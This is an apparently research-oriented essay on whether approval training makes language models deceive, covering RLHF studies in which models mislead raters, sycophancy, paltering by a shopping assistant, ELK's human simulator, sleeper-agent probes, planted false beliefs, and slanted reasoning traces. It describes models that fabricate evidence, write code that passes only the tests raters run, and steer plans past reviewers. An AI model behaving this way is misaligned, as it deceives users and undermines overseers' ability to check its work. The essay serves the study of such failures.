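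A commenter on *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI* gives an example of the first situation. Raters score a system's reports on its own activity and consistently prefer the polite ones. Eventually the reports become so smooth that raters struggle to find signs of trouble. The system has become very good at seeming well behaved, and we can explain this without assuming it has a strategy.

### Four routes to a misleading answer

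The same weights determine what a model says and store what it has learned about the world, so training could change either. There are at least four ways a model could end up giving a false answer that raters like.

| Route | What the model encodes about the claim | Does that shape the answer? | The nearest car seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth is encoded and overridden | It is false | Yes | Heard the grinding |
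| The truth is encoded and ignored | It is false | No | Does not care |
| A false belief replaces the truth | It is true | Yes | Talked himself into it |
| The truth is never computed | Nothing either way | No | Repeats the pitch |

The first two are represented falsehoods. The last two are unrepresented deception if the model gives the answer because training rewarded it, and ordinary mistakes if not.

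The answer alone can't show which process produced it. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and denies it, which looks like a cover-up. A language model also picks its words partly at random, so even one that strongly favours the truth will sometimes say something false.

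Shkolnikov proposes looking for evidence of the first route by comparing two kinds of false answer. A model that has made money from an illegal trade gains by denying it, while a model that made no such trade gains nothing by confessing to one. If the model leans towards a falsehood only when it stands to gain, the benefit of misleading someone probably explains part of this. If it leans towards both kinds of falsehood, something else is wrong with it.

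The fourth route is easy to overlook because a model will usually explain itself when asked. A model that later admits its answer was wrong may have worked this out only when someone asked. Something similar can happen when a user tells a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". If the model always takes its most likely next word, every replay of the game reaches the same internal state. If the user then asks for the number and the model now chooses its words at random, it may say 7 in one replay and 3 in another. It can't have settled on 7 in the first game and 3 in the second, because the two games were identical until the question arrived.

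Some evidence suggests that the third route is possible, though it doesn't come from training on human approval. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. They asked each model how likely its answer was to be true. Two of the models rated their false answers at 0.84 and 0.87 on average, about as high as their correct ones. Asad and colleagues write that these models behave as though they believe the falsehood. The models may not actually believe it, since a model trained to give a wrong answer might also give a wrong report about that answer.

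Ordinary training probably takes the third route, changing the fact within the model, least often. A model that already encodes a fact may use it in many tasks, and changing what it tells raters about that fact takes a smaller adjustment than changing the fact everywhere. So if the model encodes the truth, training will probably teach it to override or ignore that truth. If it doesn't, training will probably still reward a convincing answer. This is a guess based on how training works, and it could be wrong for facts that the model uses for nothing else.

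### Do Trivers's conditions hold for a model?

Self-deception benefits people if it reduces the risk of detection or the punishment enough to outweigh the harm from the false belief. The risk of detection, the punishment and the harm from a false belief all look different for a model.

Trivers originally argued that self-deception helps deceivers avoid detection, but a rater reading text sees no face and hears no voice. Thin detail can give away a human liar even in writing, but a language model can produce detail about anything. Falsehoods that a model represents as false might still read differently from its sincere mistakes, and raters might notice the difference, but the human evidence gives little reason to expect this.

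Lying may also take a model very little effort. A standard language model does essentially the same amount of computation for each piece of a word, true or false, so it can't hesitate as people do when they lie. Keeping track of both the truth and the lie could still use some of that limited computation.

A model also doesn't need to believe a claim to defend it. Asad and colleagues asked models to rate how likely each answer was to be true and how firmly they could defend it if challenged. When they told Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to give a false answer that seemed honest, it rated the answer's chance of being true at 0.07 and its ability to defend it at 0.44. When they also asked for the highest confidence it could justify, the defense rating rose to 0.85 and the truth rating fell to 0.05. Part of that rise came from the model following the instruction. Smaller gaps in the same direction appeared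 when nobody had asked for a falsehood.

This kind of confidence seems to matter to readers. In 78% of comparisons between two deceptive answers to the same prompt, readers said they'd be more likely to follow the one with the higher defence score. The answers may have differed in other ways, and all the scores are the models' own reports. But the result counts against assuming that a model has to deceive itself to sound confident.

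People may punish a sincere mistake less than a lie, but under ordinary reward, raters score the text, so a wrong answer they catch gets the same low score whether or not the model represented it as false. Raters might score an answer less harshly if it seems sincere, but a lying model can write that answer too.

The disadvantage of holding a false belief carries over to models, at least partly, because developers train the same weights on many tasks. If a model came to encode a false fact about a programming library because raters liked hearing it, the model would write broken code with that library and lose reward for it. As with Pinker's thermometer, the better adjustment is to keep encoding the fact correctly and change what the model says to raters. The model loses no reward on other tasks when nothing else it does depends on the fact.

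Audiences reward confidence in models as they do in people, and false beliefs can still be a disadvantage. Self-deception's advantages in avoiding detection, saving effort and reducing punishment mostly don't carry over to ordinary training. Without them, Trivers's argument gives no reason to expect a model to stop representing the truth *in order to* deceive better.

Trivers set out to explain why people who have seen the evidence would hide it from themselves. A model that never worked out the answer can mislead raters without such a reason, because it has nothing to hide from itself. The update rule will still reward its confident guess.

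### Knowing the truth helps a deceiver get past checks

There is also a good argument that knowing the truth helps a deceiver, who can then put false claims where nobody will look and avoid lying about anything the listener already knows. A car seller who knows the gearbox is failing can suggest a short test drive on a flat road, while one who is just repeating the pitch may agree to a long hill that could expose the fault. *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI* takes a similar view of where models are heading. It suggests that if models of GPT-4's generation flattered people without deliberate deceit, this was only because they weren't capable enough, and it expects that limitation to go away.

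However, training can do some of this choosing by itself. Before their main experiment, Wen and colleagues watched how people judged computer programs. On average, people ran 2.4 simple tests on each program and avoided complicated inputs. Wen and colleagues therefore gave their model full reward for any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem, out of an average of 34. This reward penalizes errors on simple inputs but not on large ones, so training should remove the first kind and leave the second, as a programmer trying to deceive evaluators would. The model doesn't have to represent which tests people run, or that the program fails the others.

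Training can only select for answers that pass the checks raters have already made. A model that encodes the truth and has some idea of how people check could adapt to a new kind of question immediately. How much this advantage matters depends on how much raters check.

In this invented example, a hedged answer always gets 50% approval, and a confident false one gets 70% if nobody checks it. With probability *q*, a check exposes the falsehood and the rater rejects the answer. A model that encodes the truth can avoid half of those checks, but keeping track of both the truth and the falsehood lowers its approval by 2 percentage points.

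| Chance that a check exposes the falsehood | Hedged answer | Confident, truth not encoded | Confident, steering round checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 70% | 68% |
| 20% | 50% | 56% | 61% |
| 60% | 50% | 28% | 47% |

Encoding the truth becomes an advantage once *q* passes about 6%, and hedging does better than both kinds of falsehood once *q* passes about 51%. Unrepresented deception should therefore do best where raters can check very little, and knowing deception should do best where they check enough to catch careless falsehoods but not careful ones.

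The prediction is a bit less secure than the table suggests, because the 2-point penalty may be close to zero. Without it, the two confident strategies tie when nobody checks, and which one training produces probably depends on what the model encoded beforehand. Questions that raters can't check are often hard for the model too, which favours the strategy in which it never computes the truth. But the model also answers questions that raters can check, and rewarding correct answers to those may teach it to work out the truth more generally.

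*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), a theoretical paper, examines what happens when raters see only part of what a system did. In its examples, an agent carries out tasks on a user's computer and a human judges it from a log file. The agent may learn "deceptive inflation", behaving in ways that make the human systematically overestimate how well it did. It may also learn "overjustification", doing a worse job than it could to keep the human from underestimating it, for instance by filling the log with detail the human would rather not see. Deceptive inflation concerns the gap between what happened and what the human thinks happened, so an agent could produce it whether or not it represents that gap. The examples are deliberately simple and show that these behaviors can arise under approval training, but they don't measure how often that happens.

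### Saying what a person would believe

A model could also learn to predict the rater's opinion and report that. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) make this the central worry of their research in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond with machinery too complicated for people to follow. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show. Developers add a second part, the reporter, and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can train it only on cases where people are confident of the answer.

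At least two reporters would do well in that training. The "direct translator" puts into words what the predictor has inferred about the diamond. The "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that as its answer. Their answers match in easy cases but differ when a robber takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing a convincing picture of it, because the simulator then answers that the diamond is safe.

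If the people labelling the training data never make mistakes, the honest reporter and the simulator score equally well, and Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* observes that training then favours neither. Labelling mistakes favour the simulator. If people mislabel 20 cases out of 1,000, the simulator copies all 20 errors and gets a perfect score, while the honest reporter is marked wrong on those 20.

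This is mostly not unrepresented deception, because Christiano and colleagues count an example as a failure only if the answer is plainly wrong and the model represents the truth. The predictor encodes the fact that the diamond is gone, but the reporter doesn't use that part of the predictor.

In one variation, they consider training the reporter to answer as early as possible in the predictor's computation. An honest reporter can answer once the predictor has established whether the diamond will be stolen, while a simulator must wait until it has also established whether the video will contain a clue. But a dishonest reporter might be able to answer even earlier. Suppose the robber has tampered with the camera so well that nobody will ever notice, and he'll take the diamond only if he can do so undetected. At that point the predictor hasn't yet established whether he will steal it, but it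 is already clear that the human will think the diamond is safe. The reporter can therefore answer "safe" before anything in the model encodes that the answer is false, because what the rater will think is easier to work out than what is true.

Christiano and colleagues were looking for a training method that works in the worst case, so one conceivable failure was enough to rule a method out. They don't claim that models will usually become human simulators. They think it plausible that translation is more natural to learn, since the predictor already has a model of the situation, while a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But they argue that translation gets harder as the predictor's model of the world grows larger and less like ours, while the human to be simulated gets no more complex.

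The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes proposals for detecting a simulator by looking for the model of people it must contain. If a second model can use the reporter's activations to predict how people behave, that is a reason to suspect the reporter is a simulator. This evidence isn't conclusive, because an honest reporter also has to explain things in terms people understand, and may need a fairly detailed model of people to do so.

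### Deception that no single thought contains

In all these cases the model gives a single answer, and one can ask whether it encodes that the answer is false. In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes a case in which the deception is spread over several steps of reasoning. He imagines an AI whose developers have trained it to avoid deceptive thoughts, which would restore the watchful audience that Trivers's argument needs. While designing experiments for a laboratory, the AI notices long delays in carrying out some of its instructions. The delays occur because people are reviewing the instructions, but the AI treats them like any other obstacle. It restates the problem in abstract terms, solves it in that form, and produces a plan that happens to get past the reviewers.

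The AI also needs every step in the story for honest work, such as noticing a pattern or looking at a problem from another angle. Soares argues that deceiving the operators would in fact help the AI reach its goal, and that a system that gets better at finding useful facts may find and exploit this one without ever thinking "I will deceive them". One commenter compared the story to the economist Robin Hanson's view that people are bad at lying, so our brains supply respectable motives for what we do and hide the real ones from us.

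The story doesn't fit neatly into the four routes. The AI's abstract version of the problem includes the reviewers and how carefully each tends to check, so it contains accurate information about the people the AI misleads, but nothing in it labels the plan as misleading. The AI also never makes a false statement, so a method that looks for claims the speaker encodes as false would have nothing to examine.

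Mark Xu, who co-wrote the diamond example, read a draft and replied that people who want non-deceptive AI mostly hope to train it to report its own workings faithfully, not merely to penalise bad behaviour. He also thought that the AI in the story had failed to understand the consequences of its own actions. Soares disagreed, arguing that such an AI could understand its workings well and still not care about reporting them, and that shallow training in honest reporting would fail as the AI became more capable.

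Another commenter thought the outcome followed from how Soares set up the story. His AI applies all its intelligence to the laboratory problem and only a few trained reflexes to honesty, so it ends up deceptive. An AI that wanted to be honest as much as it wanted to finish the project would use the same intelligence to look for ways its plan might mislead someone. This criticism of the story is fair, but the commenter admits that nobody knows how to reliably give an AI such a desire. Soares calls his scenario fanciful, and a later reviewer who greatly admired the essay wanted the argument to rely less on stories.

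In at least one real case, a system that had no thoughts at all misled its evaluator. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception*, a response to Soares, recounts how the computer scientist Charles Ofria studied the evolution of simulated organisms around 2000. To stop them from replicating faster and faster, he had the simulation measure each new mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and delete the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment, stop replicating there, and start again once released.

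These organisms were simple programs, and it seems strange to say that they believed anything about Ofria. Mutants that happened to pause during the test survived it. They had to detect whether they were in the test, which is more than the salesman with the inherited pitch needs to know about his buyer. But they didn't have to represent that the measurement was wrong or that anyone was relying on it. According to the response, the deception belonged more to the environment and its overseer than to the organisms. Ofria first tried making the test harder to recognise. He eventually succeeded by watching for the behaviour he didn't want and shutting it down when it began.

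## Does training on human approval change what a model believes or only what it says?

Ofria's organisms fooled an automatic test. To see whether approval training makes a language model better at fooling people, researchers need problems whose answers they know but raters can't easily check. Wen and colleagues chose two kinds of problem. They describe their work as the first systematic study of misleading behaviour that developers never intended.

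One kind of task came from QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argued for its choice. Raters could see the passage but had only three minutes. The other kind came from APPS, a collection of programming problems. For these, raters had ten minutes and could run the model's program on their own inputs. Both models were small, with 7 billion weights each. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the arguments, and ten computing students judged the programs. All of them earned more for correct judgements.

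The question-answering model was trained twice, each time with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages. The other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models.

| Source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after | Rise in overall approval |
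|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: verdicts on arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Questions: Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs: the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

The middle columns give the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters judged to be correct. Wen and colleagues measured it on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. The models hardly improved at the tasks. With the reward model trained on verdicts, raters' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than chance. Raters weren't putting in less effort, since those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it.

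The untrained model also made up evidence, but raters sometimes found it irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, the model's made-up evidence became more convincing. When asked about the effects of redirecting funds to open-access journals, the trained model produced quotations full of economic statistics, and the rater gave the statistics as a reason for agreeing. Its programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. In one pair of wrong programs, the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed the first one the rater tried, while the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set but passed all the tests the rater tried.

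In an appendix, Wen and colleagues describe a comparison model that they rewarded for true correctness. Raters judged its outputs on 160 of the original 250 problems. It got more of them right, and its false positive rate rose much less. Training had not rewarded its explanations on the reading questions, so they were mostly unconvincing, and raters often said they were unsure. The imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, therefore seems to have made wrong answers persuasive.

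### Did the model have the answer?

These results are harder to interpret because the model was given only part of each passage. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that it cut each passage off after about 480 tokens. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, assess the shortened passages, and it classified about 86 to 88% of them as lacking enough information to settle the questions. During training, the reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, without any of the passage.

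A model in this position can't learn to be right, and its reward wouldn't reflect it if it were, but it can still learn to sound convincing. The model that Wen and colleagues started from answered "B" 88.5% of the time, and when Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models ended up giving the same letter about 98% of the time. Such a model seems much closer to the new salesman repeating the dealership's pitch than to a speaker hiding the truth about the passage.

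Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the answering model and the reward model. They also switched to a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original experiment had found no improvement. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, it barely beat chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full text. They tested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the study with human raters. The model may also still be very convincing when it answers wrongly.

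Wen and colleagues replied in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They pointed out that common training software cuts long texts, and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They had deliberately kept the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. That choice is reasonable, since real raters do approve things they haven't read. But it doesn't justify shortening the passage for the model that has to answer, because this removes information the model needs to answer correctly and doesn't imitate any weakness in the raters.

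So the reading experiment is weak evidence about what ordinary approval training does, but it is a good example of the fourth route, in which the model never computes the truth. Rewarding the model's arguments still made people approve more of its wrong answers. The programming experiment is better evidence about ordinary training, because the model usually received the whole problem. But about 30% of the problem descriptions were too long and lost their endings, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect in that experiment.

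### Why did the lie detector fail?

Wen and colleagues also used a probe to look inside their trained models. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier used a similar probe on a "sleeper agent", a model that many of the same researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. That earlier probe had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 99.3%, which means it had a 99.3% chance of giving a randomly chosen flawed output a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing would give 50%.

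On the approval-trained models, the probe did little better than guessing, even though Wen and colleagues had strengthened it by replacing the original method with a small neural network and trying many settings. They conclude that success at detecting deliberately built deception doesn't carry over to deception that arises on its own. The result clearly supports this, but the probe's failure has at least three possible causes.

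The model may have had no information that its programs were wrong. This is plausible because training rewarded it for passing two simple tests, not for working out what would happen on harder inputs. If so, no probe could have found that information in the model.

But the probe may also have measured a different property. It was trained on two one-line exchanges in which someone asks an AI whether it is helpful, and the AI answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The probe learns whatever distinguishes the activations in those exchanges, which needn't have anything to do with bugs. It could still work on the sleeper agent, whose flawed programs came with a trigger that switched it into a separate way of behaving, because any activations that changed with this switch would separate flawed programs from sound ones. The approval-trained model had no such switch. As far as anyone knows, it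 wrote good and bad programs in the same way, so this probe could have missed the bad ones even if the model had encoded every error.

The remaining possibility is that the signal was there but too weak to detect. A program can be wrong in a single line, and a small model might encode the error only weakly at that line. A probe applied to the whole program would then miss it.

The obvious next step is to train a probe directly on correct and incorrect programs and test it on new problems, but Wen and colleagues report no such probe in the main text or the appendices. It would need to compare correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem, or it might only learn to recognise hard problems. If it succeeded, the model would have encoded something about its errors, and the misleading programs would better fit the second route, in which the truth is encoded and ignored. If it failed, the model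 might still have encoded its errors too faintly for the probe to detect. The mismatch between "Are you helpful?" and "Is this program correct?" is enough to explain why the existing probe failed, so its failure fits the fourth route but hardly supports it over the second.

### Claims that no longer follow beliefs

Giving the model the facts avoids this problem, because there is then no doubt about what it could know. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Machine Bullshit* with a simulated shopping assistant. The customer sees three products and their prices and asks for a particular feature. The assistant also has a private list of product details, which shows that the cheapest product has the feature, shows that it doesn't, or leaves the question open. Liang and colleagues compared what Llama-3-8B told customers before and after RLHF aimed at immediate customer satisfaction.

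| What the private list says | Claims the product has the feature, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

An older model, Llama-2-7B, changed in much the same way. When the list doesn't mention a feature, the assistant has no truth about the product to suppress, though it may well encode the omission. Claims about such features are closest to the fourth route. When the list shows that the feature is missing, the assistant has the truth in its prompt and states the opposite two times out of three. The list still has some influence, though. After training, the assistant was about 30 points more likely to claim a feature that the product had than one that it lacked, down from about 76 points before training.

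Having the truth in the prompt isn't the same as encoding it, so Liang and colleagues also asked the model a separate multiple-choice question about whether the product had the feature. They took the probability that it gave to "yes" as its belief, *p*. They then compared these beliefs with its claims to customers using the Bullshit Index, named after Frankfurt's idea of speech that is indifferent to truth:

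$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma}\sqrt{q(1-q)}.$$

Here *μ*<sub>1</sub> is the model's average belief when it tells the customer "yes", *μ*<sub>0</sub> is its average belief when it says "no", σ is the standard deviation of all its beliefs, and *q* is the share of claims that are "yes". *r* is an ordinary correlation in which one of the two variables can only be yes or no. An index near 0 means claims depend closely on beliefs, and an index near 1 means they hardly depend on them.

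Take four products, and suppose that the model's beliefs that they have the feature are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1.

| What it tells customers, in that order | *r* | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, no, no | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Yes, yes, yes, no | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Yes, no, no, yes | 0 | 1 |
| No, no, yes, yes | −0.99 | 0.01 |

In the second row, the speaker's average belief is 0.63 when the answer is "yes" and 0.1 when it is "no". The standard deviation is 0.35 and three quarters of the claims are "yes", which gives *r* = 0.65. The last row is a systematic liar, who gets the same low index as the honest speaker because he also has to keep track of the truth, so the two can be distinguished only by the sign of *r*.

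RLHF raised the index by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model becomes "uncommitted to reporting" the truth rather than confused about it.

In this experiment, training probably changed what the model said and left its beliefs more or less unchanged, but the index alone doesn't establish this. If training had convinced the model that nearly every product had every feature, its beliefs would have bunched together near 1, and the correlation between its beliefs and its claims could have fallen too. The better evidence is that the trained model often claimed a product had a feature even when it gave that a low probability in the multiple-choice question.

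The index also can't distinguish indifference from a very common kind of lying. Our used-car seller wants every sale, so unlike the liar in the last row, he tells the truth about good cars. He lies only about the rest, which means he says "yes" every time. So does a man who calls every car sound without caring whether it is. The formula gives no value for either man, because neither has ever said "no". If each said "no" a few times at random, both would score close to 1. A high index therefore fits the first route, where the model encodes the truth and overrides it, just as well as the second, where it ignores the truth.

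There is also some doubt about whether answer probabilities measure belief. They are still a form of output, and training on human approval could change how a model answers multiple-choice questions without changing anything deeper, which Liang and colleagues list as a limitation. Some of their figures are also inconsistent. For GPT-4o-mini, in a different test without a before-and-after comparison, they print a correlation of −0.48 and an index of 0.952, but their own formula gives an index of 0.52. The other entries in the same set are off in the same way, as if each correlation were ten times too large, so this may be a misprint. The figure of 0.285 comes from a separate analysis.

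The more important limit is that the facts were in the prompt, so the model only had to read the list to give a correct private answer. The experiment supports the first two routes for facts that a model can look up, but it doesn't test whether approval training changes facts stored in a model's weights.

### Misleading people with true statements

RLHF also made the shopping assistant better at paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer wants a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. Two of the available vacuums have one, but the cheapest one's filter isn't specified. Before training, the assistant names the two that qualify. After training, it recommends the cheapest, saying it "may meet your requirement", and praises it for being bagless and corded, with no battery to run out.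 It doesn't mention that the vacuum is heavy and noisy.

Paltering, or misleading someone with only true statements, requires knowledge that an ordinary false claim doesn't. A seller who knows nothing about a car can still say it is in good condition. To palter, he has to know which statements are true and leave out those that would correct the buyer's false impression. If he were guessing, he would say some false things and might mention a fault by accident.

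I don't think the assistant has to represent the impression as false. A car salesman can learn to mention the new clutch and the careful previous owner, and to skip the bad points, without ever asking what the buyer will conclude. A model with a trained habit of this kind has to encode the details correctly and encode which of them customers like, but it doesn't also have to represent that the customer is being misled. Paltering is therefore good evidence that the model still has the relevant facts, which counts against the third and fourth routes, but it is weaker evidence for the first route over the second.

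Liang and colleagues found that paltering became more common after RLHF, with a reported rise of 57.8% on the shopping scenarios, and that it did more damage. They estimated how much each kind of misleading language lowered the value of customers' eventual choices. For paltering, the estimated loss rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, while the loss from unverified claims stayed at about 0.55. However, a language model did the labelling. When ten people judged each of a sample of answers for paltering, they hardly agreed beyond chance, and the model's label matched the majority in 70% of cases. This is unsurprising because good paltering is hard to recognise without the private list.

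### When the user states a wrong opinion

A model may depart from the facts when a customer wants good news, and also when a user has already made up his mind. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with users rather than tell the truth "sycophancy". Studies of sycophancy usefully complement the shopping experiment because the relevant facts usually come from the model's weights, not from a list in its prompt.

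*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises experiments from 2025 on seven families of models. When a user stated a wrong opinion, the models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average, with a range of 46.6% to 95.1%. The researchers traced the change to the late layers, where the user's opinion overrode facts the model had learned. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) deals with the same conflict. If the earlier layers favour the right answer and the late layers override it, this is the first route.

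Agreement alone wouldn't show that. A user's opinion is also evidence, and a sincere listener sometimes ought to change his mind. Suppose a model gives 70% to answer A and 30% to answer B, and users who volunteer an opinion are right 80% of the time. After a user says B, the probability of B should be

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 63\%,$$

and the model should switch. If it had started at 95% for A, the probability of B would reach only about 17%, and switching would be sycophantic. A model that gives users too much credit might really come to encode B as the answer for the length of the conversation. That would be a temporary form of the third route, a false belief replacing the truth.

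*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) avoids some of this ambiguity by looking only at cases where a model drops a correct, checkable answer for a user's false one. It also argues that the late-layer result identifies a band of layers but doesn't explain how the user's opinion reaches them. Pandey had found attention heads (components that carry information from one part of a text to another) that were active in both sycophancy and lying. The paper objects that Pandey found them by comparing correct opinions with incorrect ones, so the heads may register whether an opinion is true and have little to do with the pressure to agree. If that is right, the finding is more interesting here, because a head that registers that an opinion is false while the model endorses it would be strong evidence that the model represents the opinion as false.

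The answer seems to depend on the model. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) used a probe on activations at the end of each sentence to predict how far a model was leaning towards the user's wrong answer. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe did 15.2 points better than a classifier given only the text. It had no clear advantage in a Falcon model, and its advantage in two Qwen models fell in between. The paper suggests that the Llama model was actively suppressing the right answer. The probe can't confirm this, because a sincere change of mind would also make the model lean towards the user's answer.

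Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, trained probes on agreement about facts and tested them on agreement about opinions, and vice versa. Some models represented the two similarly, while others kept them more distinct. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found that a model's activations mostly resembled those of a conflict-avoiding mode of sycophancy, while its answers looked more like a socially agreeable one. So one can't tell from an answer's tone what produced it, and a result from one model may not hold for another.

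On balance, this work favours the first route for plain factual questions that the model can answer correctly on its own. It offers less evidence about what causes the behaviour. *When Truth Is Overridden* notes that earlier studies found sycophancy across several kinds of training, so an override in a finished model may not come from training on human approval.

### Can training implant a false belief?

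None of this rules out the third route for lasting beliefs, and one way to test it is to try it on purpose. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used synthetic document finetuning. A language model writes tens of thousands of articles, textbook pages and other documents that take a false claim for granted. The researchers then train a second model to predict this text, mixed with ordinary web pages. One false claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

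Researchers tested whether models used a false claim in their work as well as repeating it. They checked whether a model would set the temperature to 450 when writing code for a smart oven, and whether the claim affected its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. In another test, they told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and asked what it actually believed. They also had a second model argue against the claim over four rounds. Models that had only read the claim in a prompt used it in their work but often gave it up when challenged. Most of the models finetuned on the claim stuck to it, and some tried to persuade the opposing model. Giving a finetuned model more time to reason made almost no difference.

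Blatant falsehoods were harder to implant. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but it could find the mistake in a text stating the law when Slocum and colleagues asked it to. This is a little like dual representation, except that the model could state the true version if asked the right question.

Ordinary truth probes inside the models classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. But the probes gave much the same results for models that had only read the claim in a prompt, and those models dropped it when challenged, so Slocum and colleagues tried a stricter test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, trained new probes to tell false from true, and tested each probe on a subject it hadn't seen in training. These probes caught most of the false claims, but they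 missed every claim about an invented event dated after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. The model may not have disbelieved even the claims they caught, because the synthetic documents contained unusually many expressions of surprise, which could have left a trace that the probes detected.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used the Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of a network into the words they point towards. They counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" came up while a model was stating a false claim. These words came up rarely for a claim the model had learned from synthetic documents, and much more often for false claims it hadn't trained on. Sutradhar and Roger also trained a single model to treat any claim inside a special tag in its prompt as something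 it already knew. In that model, the words were rare even for new claims.

Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for relying on the claim without mentioning the tag in its answer or in the reasoning before it. After this, the model behaved more as if it believed the claim on several tests. But they warn that the reward may only have taught it to stop mentioning the tag, and that training on a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust. The lens found few words like "false" after this stage, but it had found few before it too, so this result doesn't show that the reward produced the belief. Training on human approval has the same weakness, since raters reward answers for sounding sincere.

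The third route is therefore possible, at least for plausible claims. But finetuning on documents is very different from training on approval. Document finetuning trains the model to predict thousands of texts in which everything else fits the false claim, and Slocum and colleagues found that the variety of these texts was a large part of why the claim spread to other tasks. A rater who likes hearing that a product has a feature rewards one kind of sentence in one kind of conversation, which puts little pressure on the model to change anything else. The risk is probably greater for a popular misconception, because raters who share it would reward the false claim and its consequences across many subjects.

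Neither Wen and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues tested this directly. One could do so by choosing facts that a model already uses correctly, training it on approval from raters who believe the opposite, and then giving it Slocum and colleagues' tests. If the model told the raters 450°F but still set the oven to 350°F in its code, the training would have changed only what it said.

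## Do models reason towards the answer they were trained to give?

Many current models write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. It can run to pages, and developers often have a second model check it for problems. If the first model wrote "raters like 450, though 350 is right", the second could easily catch the false answer. But training shapes the trace as well as the answer, even when nobody scores the trace.

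To see why, split the output *y* in the earlier update rule into a trace *z* and an answer *a*. The logarithm that the rule adjusts then has two parts:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, z).$$

The first part measures how likely the model is to reason in this way, and the second how likely it is to give this answer after such reasoning. Rewarding the answer raises both. Suppose a model advises people whether to take a sum now or a larger one later, and raters who don't see its reasoning give "now" a reward of 1 and "later" a reward of 0. In half of its traces, the model dwells on the risks of waiting and answers "now" 90% of the time. In the other half, it dwells on the larger sum and answers "now" 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.55, so the first kind of trace has an average advantage of +0.35 and the second −0.35. Training will therefore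 teach the model to dwell on the risks of waiting.

Training can also change the second part, leaving the reasoning as it was but making the answer depend less on it. The model would then list good reasons for waiting and recommend "now" anyway. A reader can spot that mismatch fairly easily, but would find no such mismatch in slanted reasoning, which supports the model's answer.

### An accurate record of slanted reasoning

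In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) gave a model instructions that conflicted with its earlier training. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, in five settings. In one, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In the other four, they rewarded it for recommending the safe option, the risky option, the immediate payoff or the delayed one. The reward in those four settings depended only on the option it recommended and whether it used the right format.

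They then gave each trained model a set of principles opposed to its training and told it to reason through them. The models followed these principles less and less as training went on. They still discussed the principles, but interpreted them to fit their training. In one trace, a model argued that a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry and so raise awareness of racism. Another model, told to choose the greatest long-term benefit, took the immediate payoff and played down the larger one, reasoning that "I may not even need it in a year".

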